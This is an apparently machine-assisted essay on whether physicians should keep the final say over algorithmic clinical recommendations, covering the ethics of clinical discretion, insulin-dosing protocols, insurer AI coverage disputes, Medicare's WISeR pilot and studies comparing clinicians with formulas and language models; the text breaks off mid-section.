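# Should Physicians Keep the Final Say over Algorithmic Recommendations? The Bioethical Arguments

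## What it means to limit a physician's discretion

Clinical discretion is an individual physician's freedom to judge what is medically right for a patient and to propose it. The law, the patient's wishes, the money available and the opinion of colleagues have always limited this freedom, and medical software may limit it further. Programs now estimate a patient's risk of a stroke, mark suspicious areas on a scan, calculate drug doses and suggest treatments. Bioethicists disagree about how free physicians should remain to depart from the programs' recommendations. Some argue that this freedom harms patients, because doctors too often reject good advice for poor reasons. Others argue that patients need a physician who can overrule the software.

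### Whose freedom, and over what

Writers on medicine use "physician autonomy" to mean several things. Grosser, Düvel and colleagues (2025), in *Studying the Potential Effects of Artificial Intelligence on Physician Autonomy*, reviewed seven qualitative studies and found no agreed definition. They sorted the findings using an older list of seven components. Three concern working life: choice of specialty and location, earnings, and the nature and volume of tasks. The other four are clinical: accepting patients, diagnosis and treatment, the evaluation of care, and authority over other professionals. Of the seven, only control over diagnosis and treatment is clinical discretion. A hospital that doubles a radiologist's caseload restricts her autonomy without telling her how to read a scan.

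The definition of discretion used here follows Funer and Wiesing (2024), who distinguish it from related ideas in *Physician's autonomy in the face of AI support*. One is the medical profession's right to regulate itself and set its own standards. This right can conflict with individual discretion, since a medical society can use it to issue a strict standard that limits its members' freedom. Another is personal conscience, as when a doctor declines to perform an abortion. Funer and Wiesing think AI will not affect conscience, but this may be too hasty, because a binding recommendation about end-of-life care could well do so.

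Patient autonomy, the patient's right to decide about their own care by their own values, differs more deeply from physician discretion. A competent patient may refuse a treatment for a bad reason or for none, but a physician may not decide this way. Funer and Wiesing treat the physician's freedom as a means to the patient's good and deny that it includes any right to decide arbitrarily. Hoffenberg, in *Clinical freedom*, likewise rejected an absolute freedom to decide without regard to the patient's wishes, and accepted legal constraints and scarce resources as further limits.

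### The four principles

Much of the argument uses four principles that the American ethicists Beauchamp and Childress (1979) proposed in *Principles of biomedical ethics*: respect for autonomy; beneficence, the duty to promote the patient's welfare; non-maleficence, the duty not to harm the patient; and justice, which concerns the fair distribution of care and its burdens. Each principle binds prima facie, meaning that it holds unless a stronger duty outweighs it in a particular case. The University of Washington's *Principles of Bioethics* points out that the principles have little content without the facts of a case. Beauchamp and Childress deliberately separated non-maleficence from beneficence. In a passage reproduced in *Why Human Subjects Research Protection Is Important*, they argued that our duties not to injure people are stricter than our duties to help them.

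In medical ethics, the first principle, respect for autonomy, protects patients' decisions about their own bodies and lives. *Empirical investigation of the ethical reasoning of physicians and molecular biologists* summarizes the negative half of the principle as forbidding others to place controlling constraints on autonomous actions. A physician facing a compulsory protocol might think that this covers her, but an insulin dose is a decision about someone else's body. *Principlism and contemporary ethical considerations for providers of transgender health care* likewise separates the four principles, which serve patients, from the provider's own autonomy, a right that may sometimes burden patients. So a physician who objects to a binding recommendation cannot simply invoke respect for autonomy. She has to show that patients would fare worse under it or lose some of their own control, or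 else base her case on a different kind of right.

### What counts as an algorithmic recommendation

An algorithmic recommendation is a diagnosis, risk estimate, treatment or dose that software proposes for a particular patient. A printed guideline counts only once someone builds it into a program that uses a patient's results to produce an answer for that patient.

Risk scores are the simplest kind of algorithm that advises physicians. Cardiologists use the CHA₂DS₂-VASc score for patients with atrial fibrillation, an irregular heartbeat that can cause strokes. It assigns points for age, high blood pressure, diabetes and a few other factors, and uses the total to estimate stroke risk. Image-reading systems propose a diagnosis from a scan or photograph. *The Ethical Implications of AI in Healthcare* (Hirmiz, 2024) gives the example of Tencent's AI Medical Innovation System, which returns a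 diagnosis within seconds. A dosing protocol uses measurements such as blood sugar to calculate the rate for a drip. A doctor can also paste case notes into a large language model, the kind of system behind ChatGPT, and get back a list of likely diagnoses or a draft treatment plan in ordinary prose.

An override is a physician's decision to act against such a recommendation, and it is easier to identify in some of these cases than in others. A doctor can accept a stroke estimate and still withhold the blood thinner, because an estimate is not an instruction. A language model's reply may contain three options and a caution, so people may disagree about whether the doctor departed from it. An override is easiest to identify in dosing, because the pump either delivers the recommended dose or does not. Dosing is therefore the easiest place to start making recommendations binding.

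The four also differ in how far a physician can check them. She can work through a risk score by hand. Image readers and language models extract patterns from large amounts of data, and often nobody at the bedside can follow how the input led to the output. This is called opacity. It raises its own problems, but long before hospitals used machine learning, they constrained physicians with programs whose every rule could be inspected.

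### Constraints before machine learning

The Socialist Health Association's *A New Kind of Doctor* (1988) reports that the British Medical Association predicted the end of clinical freedom in 1912, as national health insurance came in, and again in 1948, when the National Health Service began. The account is hostile and dismisses the predictions as paranoid.

In 1983 the British cardiologist John Hampton published an editorial in the *British Medical Journal* called "The end of clinical freedom". *Why we should let "evidence-based medicine" rest in peace* (Rees, 2013) quotes its opening, "Clinical freedom is dead, and no one need regret its passing." Hampton called clinical freedom at best a cloak for ignorance. He thought rising costs had ended it and that doctors should replace it with evaluation, using new treatments only in proper trials and expensive new drugs only if they beat older,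 cheaper ones. The *International Journal of Epidemiology* later reprinted the editorial alongside Hampton's second thoughts, *The need for clinical freedom* (2011). By then, as Rees recounts, he wanted clinical freedom back because he believed that rigid guidelines, mechanical doctoring and financial control had together eroded the doctor's responsibility for the individual patient. He still wanted doctors to use published evidence, but to apply their own opinion of it to the patient in front of them.

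The dispute over guidelines came between the two essays. The founders of evidence-based medicine defined it as the "conscientious, explicit, and judicious use of current best evidence" in the care of individual patients. Critics called it cookbook medicine. Parker's *False dichotomies* lists their complaints: reductionism, uniformity, a poor fit with individual patients and a denial that clinical judgement is still needed. The founders' definition mentions individual patients, so this criticism applies better to rigid uses of guidelines than to the original idea.

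Rees, himself a critic, more usefully compares a guideline to computer code that maps facts about a patient onto an action, and he expects all such code to contain bugs. When practice differs from the guideline, the clinician may be at fault, the underlying evidence may be wrong, or the people who turned that evidence into instructions may have made a mistake. Only results in real patients can settle which. Likewise, when a physician overrides a program's recommendation, the override alone does not show who was mistaken.

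A printed guideline also leaves gaps, and each doctor fills them differently. Alan Morris, an intensive-care physician at LDS Hospital in Salt Lake City, set out to close them. *The evolution of eProtocols that enable reproducible clinical research and care methods* (Blagev, Hirshberg and colleagues, including Morris, 2012) describes the development of a program that ran on the hospital's mainframe from 1986. It issued if–then instructions for managing ventilators during a trial of a treatment for lung failure. Fourteen people, including intensive-care doctors, nurses and a respiratory therapist, attended the first meeting on the program's logic. The group used trial evidence where they had it. Otherwise, they argued until they agreed on a reasonable rule, without claiming that it was correct.

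Blagev and colleagues argue for limiting physicians' discretion because most treatments have small effects, and nobody can see which practice works when every doctor acts differently. If everyone follows the same rule, researchers can test and improve it, so their case does not depend on the program's recommendations being the best ones. Morris later objected, in *2023 MCBK global meeting*, to what he called the Hippocratic model, in which clinicians approve almost every intervention. He blamed clinicians' cognitive limits and biases for much of the unwarranted variation in care.

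The group's best-documented program sets insulin doses in intensive care. The bedside clinician accepts or declines each proposed dose, and gives a reason for declining by choosing from a menu or typing one. Clinicians at LDS Hospital accepted about 94 per cent of the proposals. That figure is hard to interpret because clinicians may accept a dose because they agree with it or because accepting is less trouble. Morris, Orme and Truwit report in *A replicable method for blood glucose control in critically Ill patients* that the share of blood sugar readings within target rose from 21 per cent with a simple guideline to 39 per cent with the program, and from 28 per cent with a paper protocol to 42 per cent with the program. However, meeting the target does not necessarily help the patient. The original target was 80 to 110 milligrams per decilitre, and the large NICE-SUGAR trial later found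 more deaths among patients whose doctors aimed that low. Blagev and colleagues then let users change the target.

Researchers have since applied machine learning to the same task. In a trial with 149 type 2 diabetes patients on ordinary hospital wards, not in intensive care, an AI system adjusted insulin no worse than senior endocrinologists did, within the trial's margin, according to epocrates' *AI-assisted insulin titration improves glycemic control in type 2 diabetes* (2025).

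### Six degrees of limitation

Hirmiz divides medical AI into assistive systems, which help a clinician, and substitutive ones, which take the clinician's place, though she admits that the two are sometimes hard to tell apart. A finer scale is more useful for questions about discretion, and the case of one patient can illustrate it.

In this invented case, a 62-year-old woman is on a ventilator with severe pneumonia. Illness has pushed up her blood sugar, and she receives insulin through a drip. Her unit aims for 150 mg/dL, the target of a teaching hospital's computer protocol described in *Computer versus paper insulin protocol for managing hyperglycemia in three ICUs* (Peckham, 2015). Her blood sugar has risen from 138 to 178 in two hours, and the software proposes raising the drip by one unit an hour. (The readings and the proposed increase come from an example in Blagev and colleagues,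 who note that no trial has compared rechecking after one hour with rechecking after two in that situation.) Her physician would leave the drip unchanged, because a nurse is about to stop the tube feeding for a scan and the physician expects the patient's blood sugar to fall without more insulin. Nobody has entered the planned stop in the program. Too much insulin could cause a dangerous drop in blood sugar, while too little would leave it high, which is also associated with a higher risk of death. The physician may be right, or she may be overestimating the effect of a short pause in feeding.

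1. Advice on request. The program is available on the ward computer, and the physician does not open it. She works from a paper chart and leaves the rate unchanged, and nobody learns that the software would have given a different answer. Working by hand has its own dangers. Gurkan Camok, who develops such software, identified six points at which staff go wrong, as Healthcare in Europe reports, among them misjudging the change in blood sugar and reading the wrong cell of the table.

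2. Advice always shown, with free override. The proposed rate appears as soon as the nurse enters the reading. The physician sees it, disagrees and leaves the drip alone, and she owes no one an explanation. She has lost only the option of not looking. Funer and Wiesing would accept that loss where a tool has proved its benefit: in their view a physician may not ignore such a tool, but she may reject a particular recommendation if she has arguments against it.

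3. Override with a recorded justification. The physician declines the increase and types "feeding stops at three". Morris's insulin program works this way, and its developers used the recorded reasons to revise the rules. Here they might add a field for planned interruptions. The entry costs her half a minute and leaves a trace that a head of department, or a lawyer, can read later.

4. Override only with a second physician's agreement. She telephones a colleague. If he agrees, the drip stays as it is. If he disagrees, or if nobody picks up, the nurse raises it. Her own judgement, however well argued, no longer suffices.

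5. A binding recommendation. The nurse raises the drip whatever the physician thinks. The physician still sees the dose before it takes effect, and she can order an earlier blood test and have sugar ready in case the level falls too far, but she may not change the dose. Funer and Wiesing wrote in 2024 that they knew of nobody who wanted to oblige physicians to follow an AI system's recommendations.

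6. An autonomous system. A sensor measures the patient's blood sugar and the pump adjusts its own rate. No physician reviews the change, and hers may discover it only when she reads the chart.

The last two degrees differ in kind as well as in strictness. If a hospital lets staff switch off an autonomous pump when they see a problem, the physician has more power in that respect than under a binding recommendation, which she can review but not stop.

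Physicians may also have less discretion in practice than a hospital's written rule gives them. Funer and Wiesing warn that recommendations can become "quasi-commands" if physicians fear being sued for departing from them, and that shortages of staff and time can keep physicians from reviewing them properly. A unit whose policy lets physicians freely override recommended doses could still, on a busy night, treat those doses almost as if they were binding.

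The scale also doesn't specify which decision the limit applies to. When Blagev and colleagues adapted the insulin program for children, the doctors would not accept a single blood-sugar target, so the developers let them choose one for each child. After seven patients, the doctors were more willing to use a common target. A hospital could require the physician to follow the computed dose but let her choose the target, or it could set the target and let her decide the dose.

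## Why physicians have discretion, and what could justify taking it away

A hospital that requires physicians to follow a computed insulin dose takes away a freedom they used to have. Whether this wrongs anyone depends on why they had that freedom. Funer and Wiesing argue that physicians had it for their patients' sake and may lose it for the same reason. On this instrumental account, clinical discretion deserves protection only to the extent that it serves patients better than the alternatives.

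### The instrumental account step by step

The argument has five steps.

1. Medicine aims to promote the patient's health and well-being, with respect for the patient's autonomy and rights.
2. Patients differ in their circumstances, wishes and preferences, and general rules cannot cover all these differences.
3. Someone must therefore fit the care to the patient, which sometimes means departing from a rule. A physician who is free to judge can do this, and can also resist pressure that has nothing to do with medicine.
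4. Physicians have this freedom only because it serves the aim in step 1.
5. So if some other means serves that aim better, others may limit the freedom.

Funer and Wiesing think that using a standard or a technology could be imperative, not just permissible, if it better serves patients' well-being and will.

The aim in step 1 has two parts, health and will, and a program may serve one without the other. Suppose that software picks the cancer drug with the longest average survival, but the patient would rather live fewer months than have constant nausea. The software has then outperformed her physician on survival but has not yet served her better.

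Step 3 doesn't follow from step 2. Rules fail to fit some patients, but physicians may not be able to tell which ones. The physician in the earlier insulin example declines the proposed increase because she knows about the planned stop in feeding and the program does not. Another physician might decline the same increase because he was frightened last week when a different patient's blood sugar fell dangerously low. Step 3 supports only the first of these refusals. Evidence is needed to establish how often real overrides resemble hers, and the answer could change as developers give programs more facts.

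Step 5 doesn't specify for whom the alternative must be better. Suppose, with invented numbers, that physicians decline a program's dose for 100 patients, which leaves 40 better off and 60 worse off by the same amount. If nobody can tell beforehand who the 40 are, making the dose binding improves all 100 patients' prospects. But suppose the physicians can recognize ten of the 40 because they know that those patients' feeding is due to be stopped. A binding rule would then harm those ten for the benefit of the others, and their physicians would know it. Funer and Wiesing make the individual patient's best interest the decisive test. They also ask whether a large benefit to many can justify more harm to a few when tools are trained on data that represent some groups poorly, but they leave the question open. A hospital could avoid part of the problem by making the dose binding except in listed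 circumstances.

Funer and Wiesing conclude that designers should build AI to promote, or at least maintain, physicians' discretion. Their premises support this only while discretion remains the better way to serve patients. If a program served some group of patients better without the physician's veto, the same premises would count against the veto.

### What a physician needs in order to use her discretion

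A physician who is free to override a program may still be unable to use that freedom well. Funer and Wiesing name information, competence and voluntariness as the conditions for using it well, by analogy with what a patient needs to make her own decision.

Physicians need information about the tool. Somebody must evaluate it before it reaches the ward, examine the data behind it and show that patients benefit from its use. The physician must then be able to judge whether its advice suits her patient. Funer and Wiesing do not require her to understand how the tool reached every recommendation. Physicians already accept treatments because trials show that they work, even when nobody can fully explain why. An explanation still helps, since it may reveal that her patient belongs to a group missing from the training data.

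Competence is the ability to bring the tool's advice into a decision that physician and patient make together. This becomes hard when the software recommends one treatment, a medical society's guideline recommends another, and the software gives no reasons that the physician could weigh against the guideline's. The physician also has to explain the disagreement to the patient. Funer and Wiesing add that people who disagree with an AI recommendation often have to produce more and better evidence than went into the recommendation, so agreeing is easier.

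The third condition, voluntariness, requires that the physician be able to choose between courses of action on medical grounds. Whether this is possible depends on the hospital and on whoever pays it. An order to follow the software for non-medical reasons violates the condition outright. Financial incentives and a workload that leaves no time to check the output can undermine it less obviously.

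In the insulin case, the physician has the information she needs if she knows that the program doesn't account for planned interruptions in feeding. She is competent if she can estimate how a short interruption affects blood sugar. She acts voluntarily if she can decline the dose without worrying about her department's compliance figures. If any of these conditions is missing, her right to override may not help the patient much.

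When physicians lack what they need to judge a program's recommendations, such as time or training, Funer and Wiesing want hospitals to provide it. On the instrumental account, that lack could also justify taking the decision away from physicians, though Funer and Wiesing do not recommend this. If a hospital cannot give its night staff the time or training to judge a program's doses, and the doses are good, patients might do better if the staff could not change them.

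### Does discretion matter for its own sake?

Critics of the instrumental account usually reject step 4, the claim that physicians have discretion only because it serves patients. The clearest test of their views is a case where good evidence shows that patients do worse when physicians are allowed to override the algorithm.

Edmund Pellegrino, an American physician and philosopher, developed an account of the "internal morality of medicine" with David Thomasma. In their account, a doctor's duties arise from the meeting between a sick, vulnerable person and someone who offers to help. By offering, the doctor performs an "act of profession", a public promise to use her knowledge for the patient's good. In *Beyond Algorithmic Oversight*, Omeljančiuk, Peičius and colleagues (2026) apply this to AI using Pellegrino's three questions for clinical judgement, which are what can be wrong, what can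 be done, and what should be done for this patient. They argue that software can help with the first two, while the third takes practical wisdom, which combines medical knowledge with the patient's values and situation. They conclude that clinical judgement must come first, that clinicians must keep their authority, and that nobody should force automation on them.

One argument for giving physicians the final say is that AI systems cannot be moral agents, because they lack consciousness and cannot take responsibility. Even if this is true, it doesn't show that each physician needs a veto. When a hospital makes an algorithm's recommended dose binding, the people on its medical committee have made that decision, and they are moral agents.

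Pellegrino's promise is also made to the patient, so a physician who insisted on setting doses herself, knowing that her patients fared worse for it, would be breaking it. Omeljančiuk and colleagues similarly concede that when evidence shows a tool reduces error in a task, declining to use it without justification is a professional failure. The internal morality of medicine therefore gives little protection to discretion that harms patients. It gives more to discretion over the third question, because whether to keep ventilating a dying man is a different sort of decision from how much insulin to give him, and a record of accurate dosing doesn't settle it.

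A follower of Pellegrino could reply that the relationship between physician and patient is itself part of the patient's good, because sick people need a physician who can act on her own judgement for them. Many patients may feel this way. But this reply treats trust as another benefit of discretion, so it is still a version of the instrumental account. Someone would then have to decide how many extra complications that trust is worth, and patients seem better placed than physicians to do so.

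Conscience is a different defence of discretion because it concerns the physician's own good. Funer and Wiesing justify professional autonomy, their name for clinical discretion, by its usefulness to patients. They don't justify personal autonomy this way, because it belongs to the physician as a human being with moral convictions. It protects her integrity by letting her refuse to take part in what she believes is wrong. It applies mainly to deep moral disagreements, such as the one over euthanasia, whereas a dispute about an insulin dose is usually about what will happen to the patient's blood sugar, which evidence can settle.

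A clinical disagreement is sometimes also a matter of integrity. A physician convinced that tonight's dose will injure her patient may feel that giving it would make her complicit, however good the program's record. Integrity then gives her a reason to ask a colleague to take over, but not to control the dose, since she would avoid complicity just as well if someone else gave it. The International Code of Medical Ethics of the World Medical Association, a federation of national medical associations, limits even the right to step aside. Under principle 29, which Funer and Wiesing quote, a physician may refuse a lawful intervention on grounds of conscience only if refusing does not harm or discriminate against the patient or endanger the patient's health. A doctor alone on a night shift, with no colleague to take over, might not meet those conditions.

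Doctors can also appeal to principle 6 of the Code to resist some binding recommendations, but it gives them little support against those based on good evidence. It requires physicians to take responsibility for their individual medical decisions and not to alter sound judgements on "instructions contrary to medical considerations". A manager's order to use a cheaper drug to save money is such an instruction, but a hospital's rule fixing a dose because trials found fewer deaths with it is not, because the tr results are a medical consideration. Choosing a worse dose despite good evidence is also hardly the sort of sound judgement the principle protects.

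The association's Declaration of Seoul, adopted in 2008 and revised in 2018, concerns clinical independence, which is physicians' freedom to use their professional judgement without undue outside influence. The association defends this freedom as essential to good care and central to medical professionalism, though it accepts that physicians must take account of available resources. The first justification fails when discretion makes care worse. The second could still hold, but it would require patients to accept worse treatment because independence is part of being a doctor, and they could fairly ask why that should matter more than their health.

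### Whose interests the freedom protects

The World Medical Association represents doctors, which raises an old suspicion that the profession uses "autonomy" as a respectable name for its interest in status and income.

EMARKETER's *Doctors and AI advocates clash over who should make clinical decisions* reports a survey by Sermo, an online network for physicians, in which 99 per cent of respondents wanted physicians to keep final authority over AI-assisted recommendations. None thought that AI should manage routine clinical decisions without a physician's oversight. EMARKETER gives no sample size. The question also does not distinguish between very different limits on physicians' authority. A physician might object to an autonomous system but accept having to justify an override in writing, or want the last word on chemotherapy but not on insulin. Nor did the reported questions ask whether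 physicians should keep their authority if patients did worse as a result, which is the central question for the instrumental account.

Lamberts, Brinkman and colleagues (2026), in *The Perceived Influence of AI on the Craftsmanship of Physicians*, interviewed 20 hospital physicians in the Netherlands, recruited through their research consortium. The physicians mostly saw AI as narrowing their autonomy. They accepted it for standardized decisions but wanted room to depart from it when a case did not fit, which closely resembles steps 2 and 3 of Funer and Wiesing's argument. One radiologist said that a human can argue for departing from a protocol, while an algorithm cannot detect when it should. But most of these physicians made little active use of AI in routine care, so they were largely describing what they expected.

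*Investigating the Potential Effects of Medical AI Systems on Physician Autonomy* (Grosser, Sauerbach and colleagues, 2026) reports interviews with seven German hospital physicians who had used an AI tool that helps choose antibiotics for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. Most did not expect to lose clinical autonomy, and most expected no meaningful effect on their income. All seven still thought that AI should not replace physicians as decision-makers. Some worried about pressure to cut costs, and one imagined that health insurers "would likely advocate for listening to AI". The seven were volunteers in a trial run of an interview guide and cannot represent German physicians as a whole, but their answers count a little against the idea that doctors want the final say only because they fear losing income or authority.

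Opinions like these can show what physicians value, which tools they are likely to resist and where they have noticed software failing, but not that patients do better when physicians keep control. A self-interested motive does not refute the argument either, because people with a stake in a question are sometimes right about it. The same caution applies to the opposing view in an article in the medical journal *JAMA*, also described by EMARKETER, that AI already outperforms physicians at several clinical tasks and that keeping humans involved may make its performance worse. Two of the article's authors, the venture capitalist Vinod Khosla and the health-technology executive Neal Khosla, may have interests of their own. Evidence about patients has to settle both arguments.

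### When the algorithm works for the payer

Funer and Wiesing mostly discuss software meant to help the patient. Insurers also use algorithms to decide whether to pay for care that a physician has recommended. A refusal to pay leaves the physician free to judge and recommend, so strictly speaking it does not limit her clinical discretion. But a patient who cannot afford the care may go without it, just as if the physician had not been free to recommend it.

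The best-known dispute concerns nH Predict, a program from UnitedHealth, an American insurer, and its subsidiary naviHealth. The program compares a patient with a database of about six million others and estimates how many days of care the patient should need after leaving hospital, according to *No, the UnitedHealth AI-Denial Lawsuit Isn't New* in HEALTH CARE un-covered, a newsletter critical of the insurance industry. Gene Lokken, aged 91, broke his leg and ankle in 2022. UnitedHealthcare paid for about 19 days of rehabilitation and then stopped, and his family paid for nearly a year of care until he died. His estate and others sued in November 2023, alleging that the insurer used the program to override the judgement of patients' own physicians, as Fierce Healthcare's *UnitedHealthcare hit with class action over alleged use of AI* reported. Optum, the UnitedHealth division that now runs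 the business, denies this. In *Judge orders UnitedHealth to hand over documents in AI coverage denial case*, from Becker's, a spokesperson said that qualified physicians decide what is medically necessary and that the tool only helps to guide recovery planning.

News reports often repeat the plaintiffs' claim that nH Predict has a 90 per cent error rate. As HEALTH CARE un-covered explains, the figure is the share of appealed denials that were reversed, and only about 0.2 per cent of patients appealed. Those who appeal probably have stronger cases, so the figure cannot be taken as the error rate for all denials. The newsletter also reports that internal naviHealth documents set a 2023 target of keeping rehabilitation stays within 1 per cent of the days the program projected, and that staff who missed the target risked discipline. If that is right, the insurer's own reviewers lacked the voluntariness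 that Funer and Wiesing require, because they were formally free to depart from the projection but would have put their jobs at risk by doing so often.

The surviving legal claims are narrower than the public argument. UnitedHealth's plan documents said that "clinical services staff" and "physicians" would make claim decisions, and Judge John Tunheim let the plaintiffs proceed on the claim that the company broke this promise. The U.S. District Court for the District of Minnesota's *Order on Motion to Compel Discovery* (9 March 2026) required UnitedHealth to hand over documents about whether it designed nH Predict to replace physicians' decisions and about the savings it expected on post-hospital care, but not the source code. Magistrate Judge Shannon Elkins also cited a Senate investigation that found UnitedHealth's denial rate for post-hospital care more than doubled after it began using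 naviHealth and nH Predict. The increase is a reason to look closely, but it does not show which denials were wrong.

No court has yet decided whether the program made the decisions. In May, the court gave the plaintiffs until 31 December 2026 to seek class certification and set a trial-ready date of about 6 December 2027 (*Order Amending Pretrial Scheduling Order*, 2026). On 1 September, it let UnitedHealth amend its answer and ordered both sides to propose new deadlines (*Scheduling Order*, 2026). Georgetown Law, which tracks the case, lists another scheduling order on 18 September, so these dates may have changed.

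California's SB 1120, the Physicians Make Decisions Act, addresses by statute the question that the Minnesota plaintiffs raise through their contracts. Since 1 January 2025, it has allowed health plans and insurers to use AI to review requests for care, but not to base a decision solely on data about groups of patients. Only a licensed physician or another competent licensed professional may deny, delay or change care on grounds of medical necessity, and they must first consider the treating provider's recommendation and the patient's own circumstances. The law therefore requires a clinician to make these decisions for the insurer, but does not give the treating physician a veto. How much this helps patients depends on whether the insurer's reviewer is free to disagree with the software, since an employer could comply with the wording and still punish reviewers who disagree.

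Medicare, the US public insurance program for people 65 and over and some people with disabilities, now uses private companies' AI tools in a similar way. In January 2026 it began a six-year pilot in six states, the Wasteful and Inappropriate Service Reduction Model (WISeR). Doctors there must either ask for approval before providing certain services, such as spinal injections for pain and skin substitutes for wounds, or have the claim reviewed before Medicare pays. Financial Express's *US Medicare is testing AI to review care* reports that appropriately licensed clinicians must make any recommendation not to pay. The companies receive a percentage of the savings from denied claims and are penalized for inappropriate decisions or high appeal rates, according to HPPR's *As AI becomes part of traditional Medicare reviews* (2026).

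The program has a real problem to address. Average spending per skin-substitute service rose from about $2,300 in 2019 to $21,200 in 2024, according to figures from KFF, a health policy organization, cited by Financial Express. In CBS News' *Medicare's AI push snarls patients and doctors in errors and delays*, Mehmet Oz, who leads the agency that runs Medicare, says WISeR will give patients the care they need, "not the care some unscrupulous doctor wants to use on you". The same article describes Bill Curry, a 65-year-old cattle farmer in Oklahoma who had received spinal injections for back pain for several years. This year he drove ten hours in total to get one, because his clinic told him on the first trip that he now needed approval.

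Hannah Neprash and Michael Barnett compared the six states with the rest of the country over the pilot's first six months. HealthDay's *Reduction Seen in Services Following Launch of Prior Authorization Pilot Program* (2026) reports that they found spinal steroid injections fell by 15.0 per cent relative to the baseline, and the other targeted services by 19.5 per cent. Neprash said they could not yet tell whether the care patients went without was wasteful or necessary. The fall therefore supports the claim that WISeR saves money, but it does not yet prove Oz's claim about protecting patients.

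The pilot continues under political pressure. National Law Review's *Is the WISeR Prior Authorization Pilot Dead or Alive?* (2026) reports that the House Appropriations Committee adopted an amendment on 9 June 2026 that would bar federal funds for it, but a committee vote does not make law. On 4 November, Holland & Knight's *What WISeR Means For Healthcare Providers, Patients And Policymakers* (2026) still treated the program as active.

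### Why saving money needs its own defence

On the instrumental account, a limit on physicians' discretion can be justified if patients do better under it. A limit meant to save money may leave the patient worse off, and its defenders then need a different reason. Funer and Wiesing acknowledge one such reason, the fair distribution of scarce resources, but set it aside as a separate question.

Suppose the hospital treating the woman on the ventilator forbids physicians to order hourly blood tests and lets the insulin program test every two hours. If a trial showed that patients do equally well or better with fewer tests, the hospital could defend the rule as good care for her. If hourly testing is slightly safer but takes up a nurse whom three other patients need, the hospital has to appeal to justice. It must show that the others gain enough to make her added risk fair, and that it would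 apply the rule to anyone in her position. Evidence that the program calculates doses accurately would not establish either point.

WISeR's defenders appeal both to patients' health and to saving money. When a procedure does nothing for patients or harms them, both reasons support refusing to pay for it. The reasons conflict when an injection gives a man like Curry some relief at a price Medicare thinks is too high. Medicare might be right to refuse, but it would then owe him an argument about what else the money could do, along with public criteria and a workable appeal.

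Paying reviewers a share of the savings is hard to defend on either ground. It gives them a reason to refuse useful care, and it does not ensure that the money goes to patients who need it more. Medicare could remove that incentive by paying a flat fee for each review. Doctors who earn more by doing more procedures have the opposite incentive. Under principle 5 of the International Code, physicians must not let possible benefit to themselves or their institution influence their judgement, and Funer and Wiesing likewise exclude financial incentives from the reasons that may justify departing from a recommendation. So a doctor who orders an injection for the fee cannot invoke clinical discretion against the reviewer who refuses it.

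The reason a payer gives for refusing treatment also affects what the patient is told. If the payer says the treatment costs too much, the physician can say that she still recommends it, and the patient can appeal, look for the money elsewhere or ask whether the rule is fair. If the payer instead says the treatment is medically unnecessary, the patient may give up care that would have helped because he believes it would not.

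## Beneficence and the claim that patients are owed the better decision

A hospital might limit physicians' discretion without saving any money, simply because it expects patients to do better. The argument for doing so appeals to beneficence:

1. Physicians owe each patient the decision that best promotes that patient's welfare.
2. For some tasks, the algorithm's decision is better than the physician's.
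3. Letting the physician revise the algorithm's decision does not improve it.
4. So for those tasks, hospitals should limit physicians' discretion.

The conclusion needs premise 3 because a physician who, working alone, does worse than the program might still catch some of its mistakes. Support for premise 3 depends on studies of physicians working with software. Premise 1 is an ethical claim and premise 2 is an empirical one, but "better" in premise 2 can mean either more accurate or better for the patient. Only a decision that is better for the patient satisfies premise 1.

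### What a physician owes her patient

Taken literally, premise 1 is too strong. A surgeon who repairs a hernia competently does not wrong her patient because nine surgeons in the city would have done it slightly better. The premise is more plausible when the better option is already at hand. In the insulin example, the physician can see the program's dose on the screen. If the program chooses better doses than she does, she has no obvious excuse for giving her patient a worse one.

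Nobody knows beforehand which dose will be best, so the physician can owe the patient only the decision that the evidence favours at the time. Her duty therefore partly concerns which method she uses to decide. When she knows nothing that sets this patient apart, she should use the method that is wrong less often, even though it will sometimes produce a worse dose than she would have chosen.

Beneficence also holds only prima facie, and it gives way when a competent patient refuses treatment. A defender of the four-step argument can accept this by restricting the argument to tasks where the patient and physician already share a goal, such as keeping blood sugar within a range.

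Even then, premise 1 covers only what the physician owes her patients, so it can't by itself support a conclusion about what others may do to her. A physician who believes a program chooses better doses can follow it voluntarily, and her hospital needs no rule to make her. A rule is worth having only if physicians would otherwise reject good recommendations often enough to matter, and the rule does less harm than it prevents.

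### Clinicians against formulas

The evidence for premise 2 begins long before modern AI. In *Clinical versus Statistical Prediction* (1954), the American psychologist Paul Meehl compared two ways to combine facts already collected about a person into a prediction. A clinician can weigh them in her head, or a formula fixed in advance can combine them. Meehl found 16 to 20 studies, depending on how strictly he chose them, that tested both methods on outcomes such as success in training, reoffending by convicts and recovery from psychosis. In all but one, the formula did about as well as the clinicians or better.

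*Clinical versus mechanical prediction* (Grove, Zald and colleagues, 2000) repeated the comparison between formulas and clinicians across 136 studies. The formulas were about 10 per cent more accurate on average. They did substantially better in 33 to 47 per cent of the studies, depending on the analysis, and clinicians did substantially better in 6 to 16 per cent. The clinicians' experience made no difference to this pattern, and they did relatively worse when they had interviews.

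In many of the studies, neither method had a clear advantage. The evidence that formulas seldom do worse is stronger than the evidence that they do better. Where the two are equally good, a hospital may prefer the formula because it is cheap and quick, but beneficence gives the hospital no reason to overrule a physician.

Meehl also described a case in which a clinician should ignore the formula. Suppose a formula predicts, with high probability, that a professor will go to the cinema tonight. Someone who knows that he has just broken his leg should predict that he will stay at home. In the insulin example, the planned stop in feeding is the same kind of exception as the broken leg.

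### Language models and emergency patients

To use Meehl's formulas, someone had to reduce each patient's case to a short list of coded facts, whereas language models can read the notes directly. *Superhuman performance of a large language model on the reasoning tasks* (Brodeur, Buckley and colleagues, 2024) tested OpenAI's o1 model on the records of 79 patients at a Boston emergency department. The final version, published in *Science* in April 2026, covered 76 patients and dropped "superhuman" from the title.

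The researchers used each patient's record as it stood at three points: on arrival, when a nurse decides how urgent the case is (triage); after an emergency physician's examination; and on admission to a ward or intensive care. The model and two specialists in internal medicine each listed up to five likely diagnoses from the same text. Two other physicians then scored the lists without knowing who or what had written them. When asked to guess, they answered "can't tell" about 84 per cent of the time.

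According to epocrates, the model named the right diagnosis or something very close to it at triage in 67.1 per cent of cases (51 patients), while the two physicians did so in 50.0 per cent (38) and 55.3 per cent (42). The gap narrowed as more information arrived. By admission, in the 79 cases of the earlier version, the model scored 79.7 per cent and the better physician 75.9 per cent.

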